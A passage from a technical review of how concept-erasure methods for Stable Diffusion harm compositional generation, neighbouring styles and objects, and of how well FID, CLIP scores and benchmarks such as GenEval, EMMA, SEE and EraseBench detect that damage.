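For colour, shape and texture, the evaluator splits the prompt and asks BLIP about each part separately, for example "a green bench?" and "a red car?". The score is the product of the two probabilities of "yes". If BLIP gives 0.9 for the bench and 0.8 for the car, the image scores 0.72. If the bench is missing and its probability drops to 0.05, the score falls to 0.04. A missing object lowers the score as much as a wrong colour.

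For positions, a detector draws a box around each object. The girl counts as left of the horse if the centre of her box is further left, the horizontal gap is larger than the vertical one, and the boxes hardly overlap. For counts, each of the $n$ kinds of object named in the prompt earns $1/(2n)$ if the detector finds it and another $1/(2n)$ if the number is correct. An image with one pear and two knives would score 0.75 on the example in the table.

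GenEval, by Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), is stricter, because an image fails unless it satisfies the whole prompt. Its prompts follow fixed templates such as "a photo of a bench", and the evaluator generates four images for each. A detector finds the objects, counts them and compares their positions. To check a colour, the program cuts out the object, replaces the background with grey and uses CLIP to choose among the possible colours. In a test on 1,200 images, GenEval's results matched human annotators' judgements 83 percent of the time, while two annotators agreed 88 percent of the time. A CLIP score with a pass mark tuned for each task matched the annotators 80 percent of the time overall, but it was 22 points behind GenEval on counting.

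Komaei Koma and colleagues report results for five of GenEval's six tasks: one object, two objects, the colour of one object, position and counting. They leave out the task that requires two objects in two different colours.

### Similar FIDs, very different losses

The table shows the base model and ten of the 17 edits. The CLIP scores are for harmless prompts close to the target, and are multiplied by 100. The compositional mean is the average of the eight categories in T2I-CompBench++.

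| Model | FID | CLIP score | Compositional mean | Change in mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17.87 | 24.7 | 0.321 | |
| UCE | 18.24 | 24.1 | 0.324 | +1.2% |
| ACE | 18.34 | 23.6 | 0.321 | 0.0% |
| ResAlign-u | 18.49 | 23.4 | 0.312 | −2.8% |
| EAP | 17.46 | 23.3 | 0.299 | −6.7% |
| ESD | 17.96 | 22.1 | 0.287 | −10.5% |
| MACE | 18.82 | 22.8 | 0.267 | −16.6% |
| AdvUnlearn | 18.48 | 18.9 | 0.203 | −36.6% |
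| SalUn | 22.97 | 20.1 | 0.166 | −48.2% |
| Scissorhands | 49.49 | 16.3 | 0.118 | −63.2% |
| EraseDiff | 73.11 | 14.0 | 0.052 | −83.7% |

AdvUnlearn and ResAlign-u have almost the same FID, but AdvUnlearn lowered the base model's compositional score by more than a third, while ResAlign-u lowered it by less than 3 percent. EAP has a better FID than the base model but lowered the compositional score by 6.7 percent. FMN and RECE, which are not in the table, also improved FID but lowered the compositional score by 3.5 and 5.1 percent. UCE, ACE and SPM (which adds small adapters to the model) preserved composition best, but all three have a slightly worse FID than the base model.

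FID detected the collapses. EraseDiff and Scissorhands scored far from the other edits, and SalUn's FID rose by a noticeable five points. The remaining edits all have FIDs between 17.46 and 19.10. FID was somewhat informative within that range, since the two highest values belong to MACE and RACE, which lost 16.6 and 14.9 percent. But it did not reveal that AdvUnlearn had lost more than twice as much as either.

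The difference probably comes from how each method fails. Komaei Koma and colleagues observed that AdvUnlearn often ignores the first object in a prompt that names several. If a prompt asks for a banana and a brown dog, a picture of the dog alone is still plausible, and FID doesn't use the prompts. EraseDiff tends to put a generic figure in the centre whatever the prompt says, while SalUn and Scissorhands produce repetitive backgrounds such as brick walls. The failures of these three methods change the images as a set, which FID can detect.

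The losses were also uneven across categories. Leaving out SalUn, Scissorhands and EraseDiff, the rows of the published table give an average loss of 26 percent for 2D position, 15 percent for colour, 12 percent for texture and 9 percent for number. (The averages are the author's own calculation.)

GenEval shows a similar pattern for the 12 edited models tested on it. Nine still drew a single object about as well as the base model, with success rates of 90 to 95 percent, compared with 92.5 percent for the base model. All 12 became worse at drawing two objects together, and among those nine the losses ranged from 2 percent for ACE to 43 percent for AdvUnlearn. Many erasure papers check whether an edited model can still draw other objects one at a time, which would have missed most of this damage.

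### How closely the scores followed composition

Komaei Koma and colleagues don't report how well each score predicts compositional loss, so the rank correlations below are this report's own calculations from their published tables. A value of 1 means the edits rank in the same order, from best to worst, on both the score and the compositional mean. The last score, B-VQA, is based on BLIP's answers to questions about images for risky prompts that ChatGPT had rewritten to remove the nudity.

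| Score | All 17 edits | Without SalUn, Scissorhands and EraseDiff |
|---|---|---|
| FID on COCO | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| CLIP score on harmless prompts close to the target | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| B-VQA on rewritten risky prompts | 0.77 | 0.59 |

Much of FID's apparent success comes from the three collapsed models. Without them, 14 edits remain, and FID's correlation of 0.28 is too weak to distinguish from chance. The CLIP score remains a good guide.

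Part of the CLIP result is built in, because one category of T2I-CompBench++ is itself a CLIP score and another is one-third CLIP. Excluding those two categories makes little difference, giving correlations of 0.89 and 0.81. GenEval's average, which covers fewer edits, also correlates more strongly with the CLIP score (0.87 over all 12 edits and 0.75 without the three worst) than with FID (0.61 and 0.08).

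CLIP is poor at recognising which colour or position belongs to which object. The CLIP score probably still does so well here because much of the damage consists of missing objects, which CLIP can detect. On GenEval's two-object task, which doesn't involve colours or positions, AdvUnlearn's success rate fell from 35.1 to 19.9 percent. Its success with the colour of a single object fell by only 8 percent, but its colour score on T2I-CompBench++, where most prompts name two objects, fell by 52 percent. An edit that kept every object and only swapped their colours would be a harder test for the CLIP score, but none of these 17 edits clearly provides one.

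ResAlign-s, a version of ResAlign that puts safety first, departs from the general pattern. Its CLIP score fell by 15.2 percent, but its compositional mean fell by only 5.7 percent. Its B-VQA score fell by 41.4 percent. Prompts close to nudity mostly describe people, while the compositional prompts are mainly about objects, so ResAlign-s may have damaged the model's pictures of people more than its others.

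### Where the CLIP score is measured

The harmless prompts come from *Six-CD* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a set of tests for concept erasure. It includes pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they contain the unwanted content. Komaei Koma and colleagues give the example of changing "a naked man" to "a man". Erasure is most likely to damage images from these harmless prompts because their wording is as close to the target as harmless wording can be.

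Ren and colleagues also gave edited models the unsafe prompt from each pair and used CLIP to score how well the resulting image matched the harmless prompt. In one example, the unsafe prompt describes Iron Man watching fireworks by a lake. After an edit to remove Iron Man, the fireworks disappeared as well. For all ten erasure methods they tested, this score was lower than the CLIP score on entirely harmless prompts. The two scores first came from different sets of prompts, but the gap remained when both came from the same pairs.

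*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced AdvUnlearn, reports CLIP scores measured on COCO captions, as is usual. Its results include six edits that Komaei Koma and colleagues also tested. The table compares how far the CLIP score fell in each study, relative to the base model.

| Edit | Fall on COCO captions | Fall on harmless prompts close to the target |
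|---|---|---|
| SPM | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| UCE | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| FMN | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| ESD | 2.9% | 10.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 6.8% | 23.4% |
| SalUn | 7.7% | 18.7% |

CLIP scores fall two to five times more on prompts close to the target than on COCO captions. The two studies may have used different versions of CLIP or somewhat different copies of the edited models, but that is unlikely to explain such a consistent gap. A CLIP score on COCO captions can therefore make an edit look much less harmful than it is for prompts near the target.

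On COCO captions, the CLIP score ranks these six edits almost exactly as the compositional mean does, with only SPM and UCE changing places. It was as good a guide to compositional loss as the CLIP score measured on prompts close to the target. Prompts close to the target make the damage easier to see, but the evidence from these six edits doesn't show that they rank the edits better.

The standard scores had shown some sign of AdvUnlearn's damage. In its developers' own test, the CLIP score fell from 31.1 to 29.0 and FID rose from 16.70 to 19.34. Zhang and colleagues still concluded that the edit did not substantially harm ordinary use, and pointed out that SalUn did worse on both scores. SalUn's FID was much worse, at 33.62, but its CLIP score was only 0.3 points lower, at 28.7. AdvUnlearn's own CLIP drop of 2.1 points was large by the field's standards.

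The same edits also raised FID by different amounts in the two tests. AdvUnlearn raised it by 2.64 points in one and 0.61 in the other, although both used 10,000 COCO prompts. SalUn raised it by 17 points in one and 5 in the other. A weak correlation between FID and composition in one study may therefore partly reflect how that team computed FID. Across the six edits included in both tests, the compositional mean has a rank correlation of 0.83 with Zhang and colleagues' FIDs and 0.49 with Komaei Koma and colleagues' FIDs.

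### How reliable the losses are

Some of the percentages rest on very few images. GenEval has 100 prompts about position and uses four images for each, so the base model's score of 0.033 means that 13 of 400 images were correct. UCE's loss of 38.5 percent amounts to five images, and the gain of 7.7 percent for SPM and EAP is one image each. Ghosh and colleagues had found only about four correct images when they tested the same base model. The base model places objects correctly so rarely that these scores can't show whether an edit damaged that ability. The two-object task is much more informative because the base model succeeded far more often, on 139 of 396 images. UCE succeeded on 106 and AdvUnlearn on 79.

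The shape scores may also be unreliable. They rose after 11 of the 17 edits, by as much as 18.5 percent for RECE, and there is no obvious reason why removing nudity should improve the shapes of a model's clocks and benches. The automatic score for shape agrees only weakly with human ratings. The base model's score may also be too low. Komaei Koma and colleagues measured 0.326, but Huang and colleagues had measured 0.358 for the same model, and only four of the 17 edited models scored higher than that. These doubts matter most for edits that changed the overall score only slightly. Without the shape category, UCE's overall gain of 1.2 percent becomes a loss of about 1 percent. Leaving out shape makes little difference to the results for AdvUnlearn or MACE.

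Non-spatial relations look more stable than they are. Their scores fell very little after most edits, and Komaei Koma and colleagues describe them as the most stable part of composition. But the base model's score of 0.308 matches the CLIP score that Huang and colleagues found for this category, and CLIP scores stay well above zero even for unrelated images. EraseDiff's scores fell by 74 to 100 percent in the other categories but by only 36 percent in this one.

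The bottom row of the T2I-CompBench++ table gives an average colour loss of 29.4 percent, but the 17 rows above it average 26.5 percent. This discrepancy doesn't affect the results for individual edits.

The two benchmarks differ most on AdvUnlearn, which lost 36.6 percent on T2I-CompBench++ but only 10.2 percent on GenEval. Part of the gap arises because GenEval averages raw success rates, so the easy task of drawing one object counts for far more than position. AdvUnlearn did slightly better than the base model on that task. If each task's percentage loss is weighted equally, AdvUnlearn's GenEval loss is about 19 percent.

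The counting tasks also differ. GenEval's counting prompts specify two to four objects of one kind, and AdvUnlearn's score on them fell by 7.8 percent. Most of the number prompts in T2I-CompBench++ name several kinds of object, with up to eight of each, and its score on that benchmark's number prompts fell by 49.8 percent. The larger drop is consistent with a model that leaves out objects when a prompt names more than one kind.

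GenEval's wording may also have favoured AdvUnlearn. AdvUnlearn's training included 243 harmless prompts, each made up of "a photo of" and the name of an object from ImageNet or COCO. GenEval's prompts begin with the same words and use COCO's objects. The edit may have preserved performance on this type of prompt better than on others, in which case the loss on T2I-CompBench++ is closer to what a user would notice. Nobody has tested this by rewording the prompts.

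GenEval's detector makes mistakes. In *EPIC* (2026), a paper on handling complicated prompts, the language model GPT-5.5 rechecked 227 images that GenEval had marked as wrong and judged 190 of them correct. Those images came from a much stronger generator than Stable Diffusion 1.4. When nearly all images are correct, most of the reported errors can be the detector's. This is less of a problem for Stable Diffusion 1.4, which often does leave out objects.

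Komaei Koma and colleagues conclude that removing nudity consistently trades off against preserving composition, but their data support this less clearly than their wording suggests. By the author's own calculation, the rank correlation between successful removal and the compositional mean is −0.33 over all 17 edits, and close to zero without the three collapsed models. ResAlign-u scored 100 percent for removal on 200 risky prompts with a compositional loss of 2.8 percent, and ACE scored 99.5 percent with no loss. These prompts were not designed to get around an edit, so a trade-off might still appear for edits that have to withstand deliberate attacks.

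### When an erased object's colour moves to something else

A different kind of damage appears when a prompt mentions the target, which the compositional prompts above never do. If a developer erases "couch" and a user asks for a blue couch and a potted plant, the image should ideally show just an ordinary plant, but the plant often turns blue. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, call this attribute leakage and measure it in a benchmark called Side Effect Evaluation (SEE).

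SEE covers 79 kinds of object from COCO. Each can appear with or without a size, a colour and a material, with three options for each property. This gives 64 descriptions per object and 5,056 prompts in total. The team generated four images per prompt with each model. They tested UCE, RECE, MACE, SPM, ESD and AdvUnlearn.

To measure leakage, they used prompts that give the target a property and then name an object that should survive, as in the couch example. They checked whether the surviving object had the target's property by using CLIP to choose among labels and, separately, by using three models that answer questions about images.

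| Model | Images in which the surviving object has the target's property (by CLIP) |
|---|---|
| Base model | 35.0% |
| UCE | 52.1% |
| RECE | 57.3% |
| MACE | 58.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 60.0% |
| ESD | 60.9% |
| SPM | 61.1% |

The base model makes this mistake in about a third of images, and erasure raises that rate by 17 to 26 percentage points. CLIP alone would be weak evidence here, but the other three models' figures were within about two points of CLIP's for every edit.

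Saha and colleagues looked for the cause in the cross-attention layers, where each word's influence can be mapped onto regions of the image. For a prompt with a wooden bench and a bird, the word "wooden" mainly affected the bench in the base model. After they erased "bench", the influence of "wooden" shifted to the bird, and the model drew a wooden bird. This may be because the edit changes what "bench" contributes but leaves "wooden" with its own key and value, so "wooden" affects whatever object remains.

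They also studied how widely the influence of the target word itself spreads. This influence stayed concentrated in one area when erasure worked, but scattered across irrelevant parts of the image when the target still appeared. Across the six methods, more scattering correlated with more failed erasures, though this doesn't show that scattered attention causes the failures.

The measured leakage probably includes some harmless cases. Size is one of the three properties, and Saha and colleagues give the example of "large" moving from a couch to a donut. If the couch disappears, the donut may fill more of the picture. One control would be to give the base model the same prompt without the word "couch" and measure how often it applies the leftover adjective to the donut. Colours and materials are more convincing evidence of leakage, because removing a bench doesn't in itself make a bird look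 wooden.

Leakage and general compositional loss can occur separately. SPM had one of the smallest compositional losses when used to remove nudity, but it has the highest leakage here. The prompts may explain the difference, since SPM has little effect unless they mention the target.

Saha and colleagues argue that existing evaluations fail to identify these side effects, although they don't report FID or CLIP scores for their edited models. The usual COCO captions are unlikely to reveal leakage because they rarely mention the target. Even if they did, CLIP would still match a picture of a blue plant to both "blue" and "plant".

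Leakage also occurs with methods that don't change a model's weights. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (Dai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) used SEE to test Semantic Surgery, which subtracts the target's direction from the prompt's embedding before generation. Semantic Surgery put the target's property on the surviving object about 1.4 times as often as the weight-editing methods did. In the paper's example, "a blue car next to a dog" produces a blue dog, because the subtraction removes the car regardless of which noun "blue" describes.

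Their method adds a correction during the early steps of generation, while the image's layout is still forming. It encodes the prompt again with the target blanked out, then uses the result to guide changes to the embedding so that each remaining adjective stays with its noun. This roughly halved Semantic Surgery's leakage on SEE.

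## Erasing an artist's style: a better FID and fewer surviving styles

Developers erase an artist's style from a model so that it can no longer imitate that artist on request. A model that can no longer imitate Claude Monet should still be able to imitate Camille Pissarro, a fellow Impressionist. In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) erased Monet's style from Stable Diffusion with five methods, and most of the edited models could no longer imitate Pissarro either. They repeated the test with 39 other artists. Of the four methods they applied to Stable Diffusion 1.4, the one that preserved the fewest styles had the best FID.

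### How EMMA measures what survives

EMMA, a benchmark from December 2025, covers 206 target concepts in five domains: 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities, 40 artists' styles, 30 brand logos and seven kinds of harmful content. The five methods it tests are ESD, UCE, MACE, Concept Ablation (CA) and Forget-Me-Not (FMN). CA trains the model to treat the target as something more general, for example a cat as an animal. FMN trains the denoiser to ignore the target's name. FMN starts from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the others from version 1.4, so FMN needs its own baseline.

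For each target, EMMA tests two kinds of concept that should survive, a "similar" one that resembles the target and a "random" one that doesn't. When the target is a cat, the similar concept is a dog and the random one is a bicycle. When the target is an artist, both are other artists. The prompt for a style is "a photo in the style of" followed by the artist's name, and each model generates 30 images per prompt. Retention is the share of images in which a classifier detects the requested concept. Objects, celebrities, styles and logos each have their own classifier, and the one for styles has 129 classes.

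EMMA also measures how completely a method erases its target, using prompts that name the target and prompts that only describe it. It tests for gender and ethnicity bias as well. Wei and colleagues compute FID by comparing the images from the erasure and retention prompts with COCO photographs.

Early work on erasing styles rarely included such a retention test. *UnlearnCanvas* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed how the developers of ten erasure methods had evaluated them. Seven of the methods had been tested on styles, but none for how well other styles survived.

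### FID and retention move apart

The table shows all the results for styles and a selection for objects and celebrities.

| Domain | Model | FID | Random concepts retained | Similar concepts retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Styles | Base model (1.4) | 111.10 | 67.5% | 68.7% |
| | CA | 93.95 | 39.5% | 27.7% |
| | ESD | 86.44 | 31.3% | 20.0% |
| | UCE | 99.18 | 39.7% | 30.2% |
| | MACE | 91.85 | 62.4% | 58.1% |
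| | Base model (2.1) | 103.16 | 53.0% | 53.3% |
| | FMN | 105.13 | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Objects | Base model (1.4) | 42.85 | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| | ESD | 34.81 | 87.8% | 74.6% |
| | MACE | 43.90 | 91.6% | 79.4% |
| Celebrities | Base model (1.4) | 130.03 | 78.7% | 82.2% |
| | ESD | 84.20 | 78.1% | 68.6% |
| | MACE | 119.96 | 89.9% | 89.5% |

After ESD erased a style, FID improved by almost 25 points, while retention of similar styles fell from 68.7 to 20.0 percent. Retention of random styles also fell by more than half, so the damage reached artists who don't particularly resemble the target. *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (2026) argues that an artist's style, unlike an object, is not a compact unit that an edit can remove separately, which may explain the wider damage. ESD's results for objects fit this argument, since random objects survived much better than random styles.

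ESD and MACE did similar damage to neighbouring objects, but FID improved by eight points after ESD and worsened by one point after MACE. FMN lost nearly two-thirds of the similar styles its base model could produce, but its FID rose by only two points.

EMMA has 25 combinations of method and domain. FID improved in 16 of them, and retention of similar concepts fell in 14 of those 16, although in two cases it fell by about one point. FID worsened in the other nine, and retention fell in eight of those. Retention was about equally likely to fall whether FID improved or worsened.

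Both measures improved in two cases, MACE and CA on celebrities. MACE raised retention of similar celebrities from 82.2 to 89.5 percent, and it is unclear why removing one celebrity should make others easier to recognise. CA's gain may come from its extra denoising steps, which meant its images took about twice as much computation as the base model's. On logos, CA's FID worsened from 97.00 to 112.85 while retention of similar logos rose from 39.2 to 46.0 percent.

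Wei and colleagues summarise the FID results as showing that most methods preserve the base model's image quality. This could be true in a narrow sense, because a sharp photograph can be a good picture even if the prompt asked for a Pissarro. They also report the loss of similar concepts as a separate finding, so they don't treat FID as evidence of retention. But a 25-point change in FID is weak evidence that quality stayed the same. The images changed a great deal, and FID alone can't distinguish better pictures from ones that are just different.

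### Why losing a style can improve FID

The base model's successful imitations of a painter such as Monet look like paintings, so they are far from the photographs in the reference set. If an artist's name loses its effect, the prompt is reduced to "a photo in the style of", which probably produces something closer to an ordinary photograph. FID then improves, whether the edit was meant to erase that artist's style or preserve it.

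A one-feature example separates the two effects. Suppose photographs have a mean of 0 on some feature and paintings a mean of 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. EMMA has four kinds of erasure prompt and two kinds of retention prompt for styles. Assume each kind supplies the same number of images and the base model produces paintings for all of them.

| Edit | Images that are now photographs | FID |
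|---|---|---|
| None | none | 9.00 |
| Removes only the target style | two-thirds | 1.54 |
| Removes every style | all | 0 |

Most of the improvement in this example comes from erasing the artist's style, which was the purpose of the edit. Destroying the other styles improves FID further. EMMA's real FIDs stay far above zero, partly because its prompts cover a much narrower range of subjects than COCO does.

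The celebrity results suggest that the erasure prompts matter in practice too. Erasing celebrities with ESD improved FID by 46 points, although the model could still generate random celebrities almost as well as before. *MACE* (2024), which introduced the method of that name, found that prompts for celebrities erased by ESD produced fewer faces. Images without a close-up face may well resemble COCO's everyday scenes more than portraits do.

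The replacement an edit uses for its target probably also affects FID. In EMMA, ESD replaces a target object with an empty prompt, UCE with a broader term such as "animal", and MACE with "sky". FID improved by eight points after both ESD and UCE, while pictures of sky may have cancelled any such gain for MACE. For styles, UCE substitutes "art style", which could keep the output looking like art, and UCE had the worst FID of the four edits to Stable Diffusion 1.4. The replacement doesn't explain the difference for logos, where UCE and MACE both substitute "logo" but FID worsened after UCE and improved after MACE.

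EMMA's FID depends heavily on the prompts. Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores 42.85 on prompts for objects and 130.03 on prompts for celebrities.

### The same kind of damage with other prompts and references

*MACE* reports FID and CLIP scores under the usual COCO protocol for edits that each erased 100 artists' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 at once. It also reports CLIP scores for those 100 artists and for 100 others whose styles the edits should have preserved.

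| Model | CLIP score, erased artists | CLIP score, other artists | FID on COCO | CLIP score on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 29.63 | 28.90 | 14.04 | 31.34 |
| ESD-x | 20.89 | 21.21 | 15.19 | 29.52 |
| ESD-u | 19.66 | 19.55 | 17.07 | 27.76 |
| MACE | 22.59 | 28.58 | 12.71 | 29.51 |
| UCE | 21.31 | 25.70 | 77.72 | 19.17 |

ESD-x damaged other artists' styles almost as badly as the styles it was meant to erase. FID on COCO rose this time, but only by about one point. The CLIP score on COCO was practically the same for ESD-x and MACE, even though only MACE preserved the other artists' styles. The CLIP score did reveal the damage when the prompts named those artists, falling by 7.7 points for ESD-x and 0.3 for MACE. These figures come from MACE's own developers, but EMMA ranks ESD and MACE in the same order.

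UCE had the opposite problem. It preserved other artists better than ESD-x did, but both COCO scores collapsed, which a test of artists alone would have missed. The same paper reports a similar collapse when UCE erased more than ten celebrities while protecting only 100 others, so the cause is probably that UCE's list of protected concepts was too short to cover ordinary scenes.

*MACE* observes that FID and the CLIP score often show no consistent trend after such edits, and accepts any result within what it calls a reasonable range. Later papers still use COCO scores as evidence of preservation. *Semantic Surgery* (2025) reports that after the removal of 100 artists, FID and the CLIP score matched the base model's to two decimal places, and concludes that general image quality did not suffer. COCO's everyday captions rarely mention artists, so matching scores don't rule out damage to other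 styles, however severe. The paper does test those styles separately, with CLIP scores for 100 other artists. *ActErase* (2026) relies on the two COCO scores for its claim that erasing Van Gogh, Leonardo da Vinci and Picasso preserved the model's utility.

FID can detect damage to a style when the test is designed for it. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) computes a separate FID for each artist whose style should survive. After an edit to erase Van Gogh, its method scored 5.86 for Picasso, 2.44 for Monet and 4.80 for Caravaggio. Values this low suggest that the reference images came from the base model. The paper also tested negative prompting, which steers each denoising step away from a named concept. When it was used to erase Picasso, the FID for several other artists exceeded 90, which clearly indicated damage in a way that EMMA's FID did not.

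*UnlearnCanvas* also found closer agreement between FID and retention. Zhang and colleagues used a photo-editing service to render photographs of 20 kinds of object in 60 styles, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the results and applied nine erasure methods to the fine-tuned model. UCE had the worst FID (182.01) and the lowest average retention, while CA had the best FID (54.21) and the second-highest retention. Across the nine methods, the rank correlation between better FID and higher average retention is 0.90. A likely reason is that the reference set also contained stylised images, so losing a style made the output less similar to that set.

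EMMA's FID therefore improves mostly because imitations of paintings are being compared with photographs, and it would be wrong to expect the same reversal under the usual COCO protocol. That protocol has a different weakness, because its scores barely change even when other artists' styles are severely damaged.

### How far to trust the style classifier

EMMA's classifier recognised the requested artist in only about two-thirds of the base model's images. Either the model imitates some artists badly or the classifier misses good imitations. Zhang and colleagues found evidence that generated images are harder to classify. A classifier trained on WikiArt, a collection of real artworks, correctly classified 85.4 percent of other images from the collection but only 56.7 percent of images from a generator fine-tuned on it. *Measuring the Success of Diffusion Models at Imitating Human Artists*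 (2023) reported a higher figure using CLIP, which identified the artist in 81.0 percent of Stable Diffusion 1.5's imitations of 70 artists. However, CLIP had only 73 labels to choose from, and Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder.

A weak classifier matters less if it is equally weak before and after the edit, but it may not be. Wei and colleagues compared their object classifier's labels with labels people had assigned to the same images. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.97 for the base model's images and averaged 0.68 for images from three edited models. Those images came from prompts for the erased object, and such images are probably harder to label than images of surviving concepts. Still, some of the measured loss of objects could be classifier error. The check didn't cover styles.

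Counting only the classifier's top prediction can also overstate the loss of a style. *ActErase* uses a style classifier from the same source as EMMA's and reports its top three and top five predictions as well as its first. After another method, ConceptPrune, erased Picasso, the classifier never ranked Picasso first, but it ranked him in the top five for 48 percent of the images. If EMMA counts only top predictions, a picture that still looks Impressionist would fail when the classifier attributes it to the wrong Impressionist.

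These errors are unlikely to explain ESD's result. The same classifier recognised similar styles in 58.1 percent of MACE's images and 20.0 percent of ESD's, so it can recognise styles in an edited model's output. The CLIP scores in *MACE* show the same large gap without using that classifier. Chance is not a plausible explanation either, since one prompt for each of 40 styles gives 1,200 images per method. Results for a single artist are much less certain, because with 30 images a retention rate near 69 percent has a margin of error of about 17 points.

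Newer tests address the weak baseline by choosing styles more carefully. *D-Scope* (2026) found that the classifier released with *UnlearnCanvas* correctly identified fewer than 10 percent of styles in images from two other generators. Its developers trained a new classifier for each generator and kept only the ten of 50 styles that the new classifier recognised at least 80 percent of the time before any edit. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses ten artists whom Stable Diffusion already imitates faithfully, and uses the language model GPT-5 to judge style.

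## Erasing "cat": distorted tigers and what human raters saw

A retention test like EMMA's would usually pass an image of a tiger with a misplaced leg, because the classifier only has to recognise a tiger. In *Erasing More Than Intended*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) from Google, McGill University and Rice University looked for visible defects as well as lost concepts. They built the EraseBench benchmark and applied it to edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They also asked people to compare images generated before and after an edit.

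### Four kinds of related concept

EraseBench pairs each target with concepts that should survive its removal. It covers four kinds of relation.

| Relation | Target | Should survive |
|---|---|---|
| Visual similarity | cat | tiger, cheetah, lynx, panther |
| Similar artists | Vincent van Gogh | Paul Cézanne, Émile Bernard |
| Subset and superset | goldfish | guppy, clownfish |
| Paired words | sun | moon |

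The third name is imprecise, because guppies and goldfish are different kinds of fish, and neither includes the other. Most of these pairs belong to the same category, like lemon and lime. Paired words, such as lock and key or cup and saucer, often occur together but need not look alike.

The team used language models to suggest related concepts, then removed any that existing generators drew poorly. Gemini Flash, a Google model, wrote more than ten prompts for each remaining concept. The prompts range from "A tiger" to a full sentence about a tiger on a rocky outcrop. Each image model generated ten images per prompt.

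The five methods are ESD, UCE, MACE, AdvUnlearn and Receler. Receler adds small "eraser" layers after the cross-attention layers and trains them against adversarial prompts. It is also designed to confine the change to the part of the image where the target concept would appear.

EraseBench includes some sensitive targets, such as nudity, whose neighbouring concept is the Venus de Milo. The paper gives only a combined score for erasure and retention on these targets, which doesn't show how much erasure degraded images of the neighbouring concepts. The detailed evidence comes from harmless targets such as cats, goldfish and painters.

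### What a classifier still recognised

Amara and colleagues used CLIP as a classifier, which picks the label that best fits each image. We can't infer from a fall in recognition how far the average CLIP score would have fallen.

The first column of figures shows how often CLIP still recognised the ten targets in the visual similarity group. The other columns show retention.

| Model | Target still recognised | Similar objects | Similar artists | Paired words |
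|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 86.5% | 85.0% | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% | 61.0% | 86.1% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 66.4% | 49.2% | 70.7% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 65.9% | 40.3% | 70.6% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% | 22.8% | 57.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 64.3% | 27.4% | 64.6% |

UCE preserved nearly all the similar objects, while the other four methods lost about 20 percentage points on them. Similar artists were preserved less well than similar objects, as in EMMA. After Receler erased one artist, CLIP recognised similar artists a third as often as before.

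UCE's high retention partly reflects incomplete erasure, since CLIP still recognised 41.8 percent of the objects UCE was supposed to remove. But that isn't the whole explanation, because UCE preserved more of the similar artists than MACE did, even though UCE and MACE left target artists recognisable about equally often (21.1 and 20.2 percent).

The damage was local. After the team erased "cat", "goat" or "seal", CLIP still recognised every hot air balloon and house that the five edited models generated. Averaging scores over mixed captions would make such damage harder to detect.

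Results for single concepts are less dependable than the averages. Recognition of seals rose from 53 percent in the base model to 74 percent after UCE had supposedly erased them. The labels probably overlapped, because the test also included fur seals, gray seals and harbor seals. The averages can also hide large losses. When UCE erased "goat", recognition of sheep fell from 99 to 37 percent, while recognition of bighorn sheep barely changed.

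### Defects in the surviving images

Many images still showed the right concept but had defects. Amara and colleagues describe misaligned body parts, cropped or shrunken subjects, garbled text and a lack of sharpness. They measured these defects with Rich Automatic Human Feedback (RAHF), a model that predicts how people would rate an image.

In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) trained a model called RAHF on ratings of about 16,000 generated images. Three people marked the flawed areas of each image, such as extra or missing limbs, distorted objects and excessive blur, and rated the image's plausibility from 1 to 5. RAHF predicts the average rating and produces a heat map of the flaws.

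On about 1,000 new images, RAHF's plausibility scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the human ratings. PickScore, a version of CLIP trained to predict which images people prefer, had a correlation of only 0.01. CLIP's features do contain some information about defects, since another version that the team trained on the plausibility ratings reached 0.39.

The table shows RAHF's defect score for images of related concepts after each of four targets was erased. Higher scores mean fewer defects, and 100 is the maximum.

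| Model | "Cat" erased | "Goat" erased | "Lock" erased | "Goldfish" erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 87.7 | 83.2 | 85.2 | 84.2 |
| UCE | 72.4 | 75.0 | 78.9 | 74.6 |
| MACE | 73.5 | 72.0 | 72.8 | 72.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 74.6 | 69.8 | 66.2 | 71.9 |

Erasing "cat" lowered the score by 13 to 15 points, or roughly 0.6 on the original five-point scale. UCE, which looked nearly harmless on recognition, scored lowest of the three edits. It scored highest for the other three targets, but still well below the base model after "goat" and "goldfish" were erased. The results for "lock" are less certain because their margins of error are wider.

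The contrast between recognition and defects is somewhat weaker than it looks, because UCE's retention of 82.7 percent is an average over ten targets. For "cat" alone, recognition of lynxes, tigers and panthers fell from an average of 93 percent to 76 percent, so CLIP detected some of the damage. AdvUnlearn's tigers might be a clearer example of the contrast, since CLIP recognised 99 percent of them, but the paper doesn't give a separate defect score for tigers.

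RAHF may also be less reliable for some of these subjects. Its training images mostly show people, dogs and cats, and its human raters tended to mark too many flaws in faces and hands. *ImageDoctor* (2025), a newer model for the same task, uses the same training data and may share these weaknesses. Amara and colleagues didn't use RAHF for artists' styles, which it was not designed to judge.

### Checking the details with questions

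A third measure, Gecko, checks whether an image contains what its prompt describes. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, designed it to work in four steps:

1. A language model marks the parts of the prompt that should be visible. For "a red colored dog", these are "red colored" and "dog".
2. The language model writes a question and an expected answer for each part.
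3. Another model discards questions that the prompt doesn't support.
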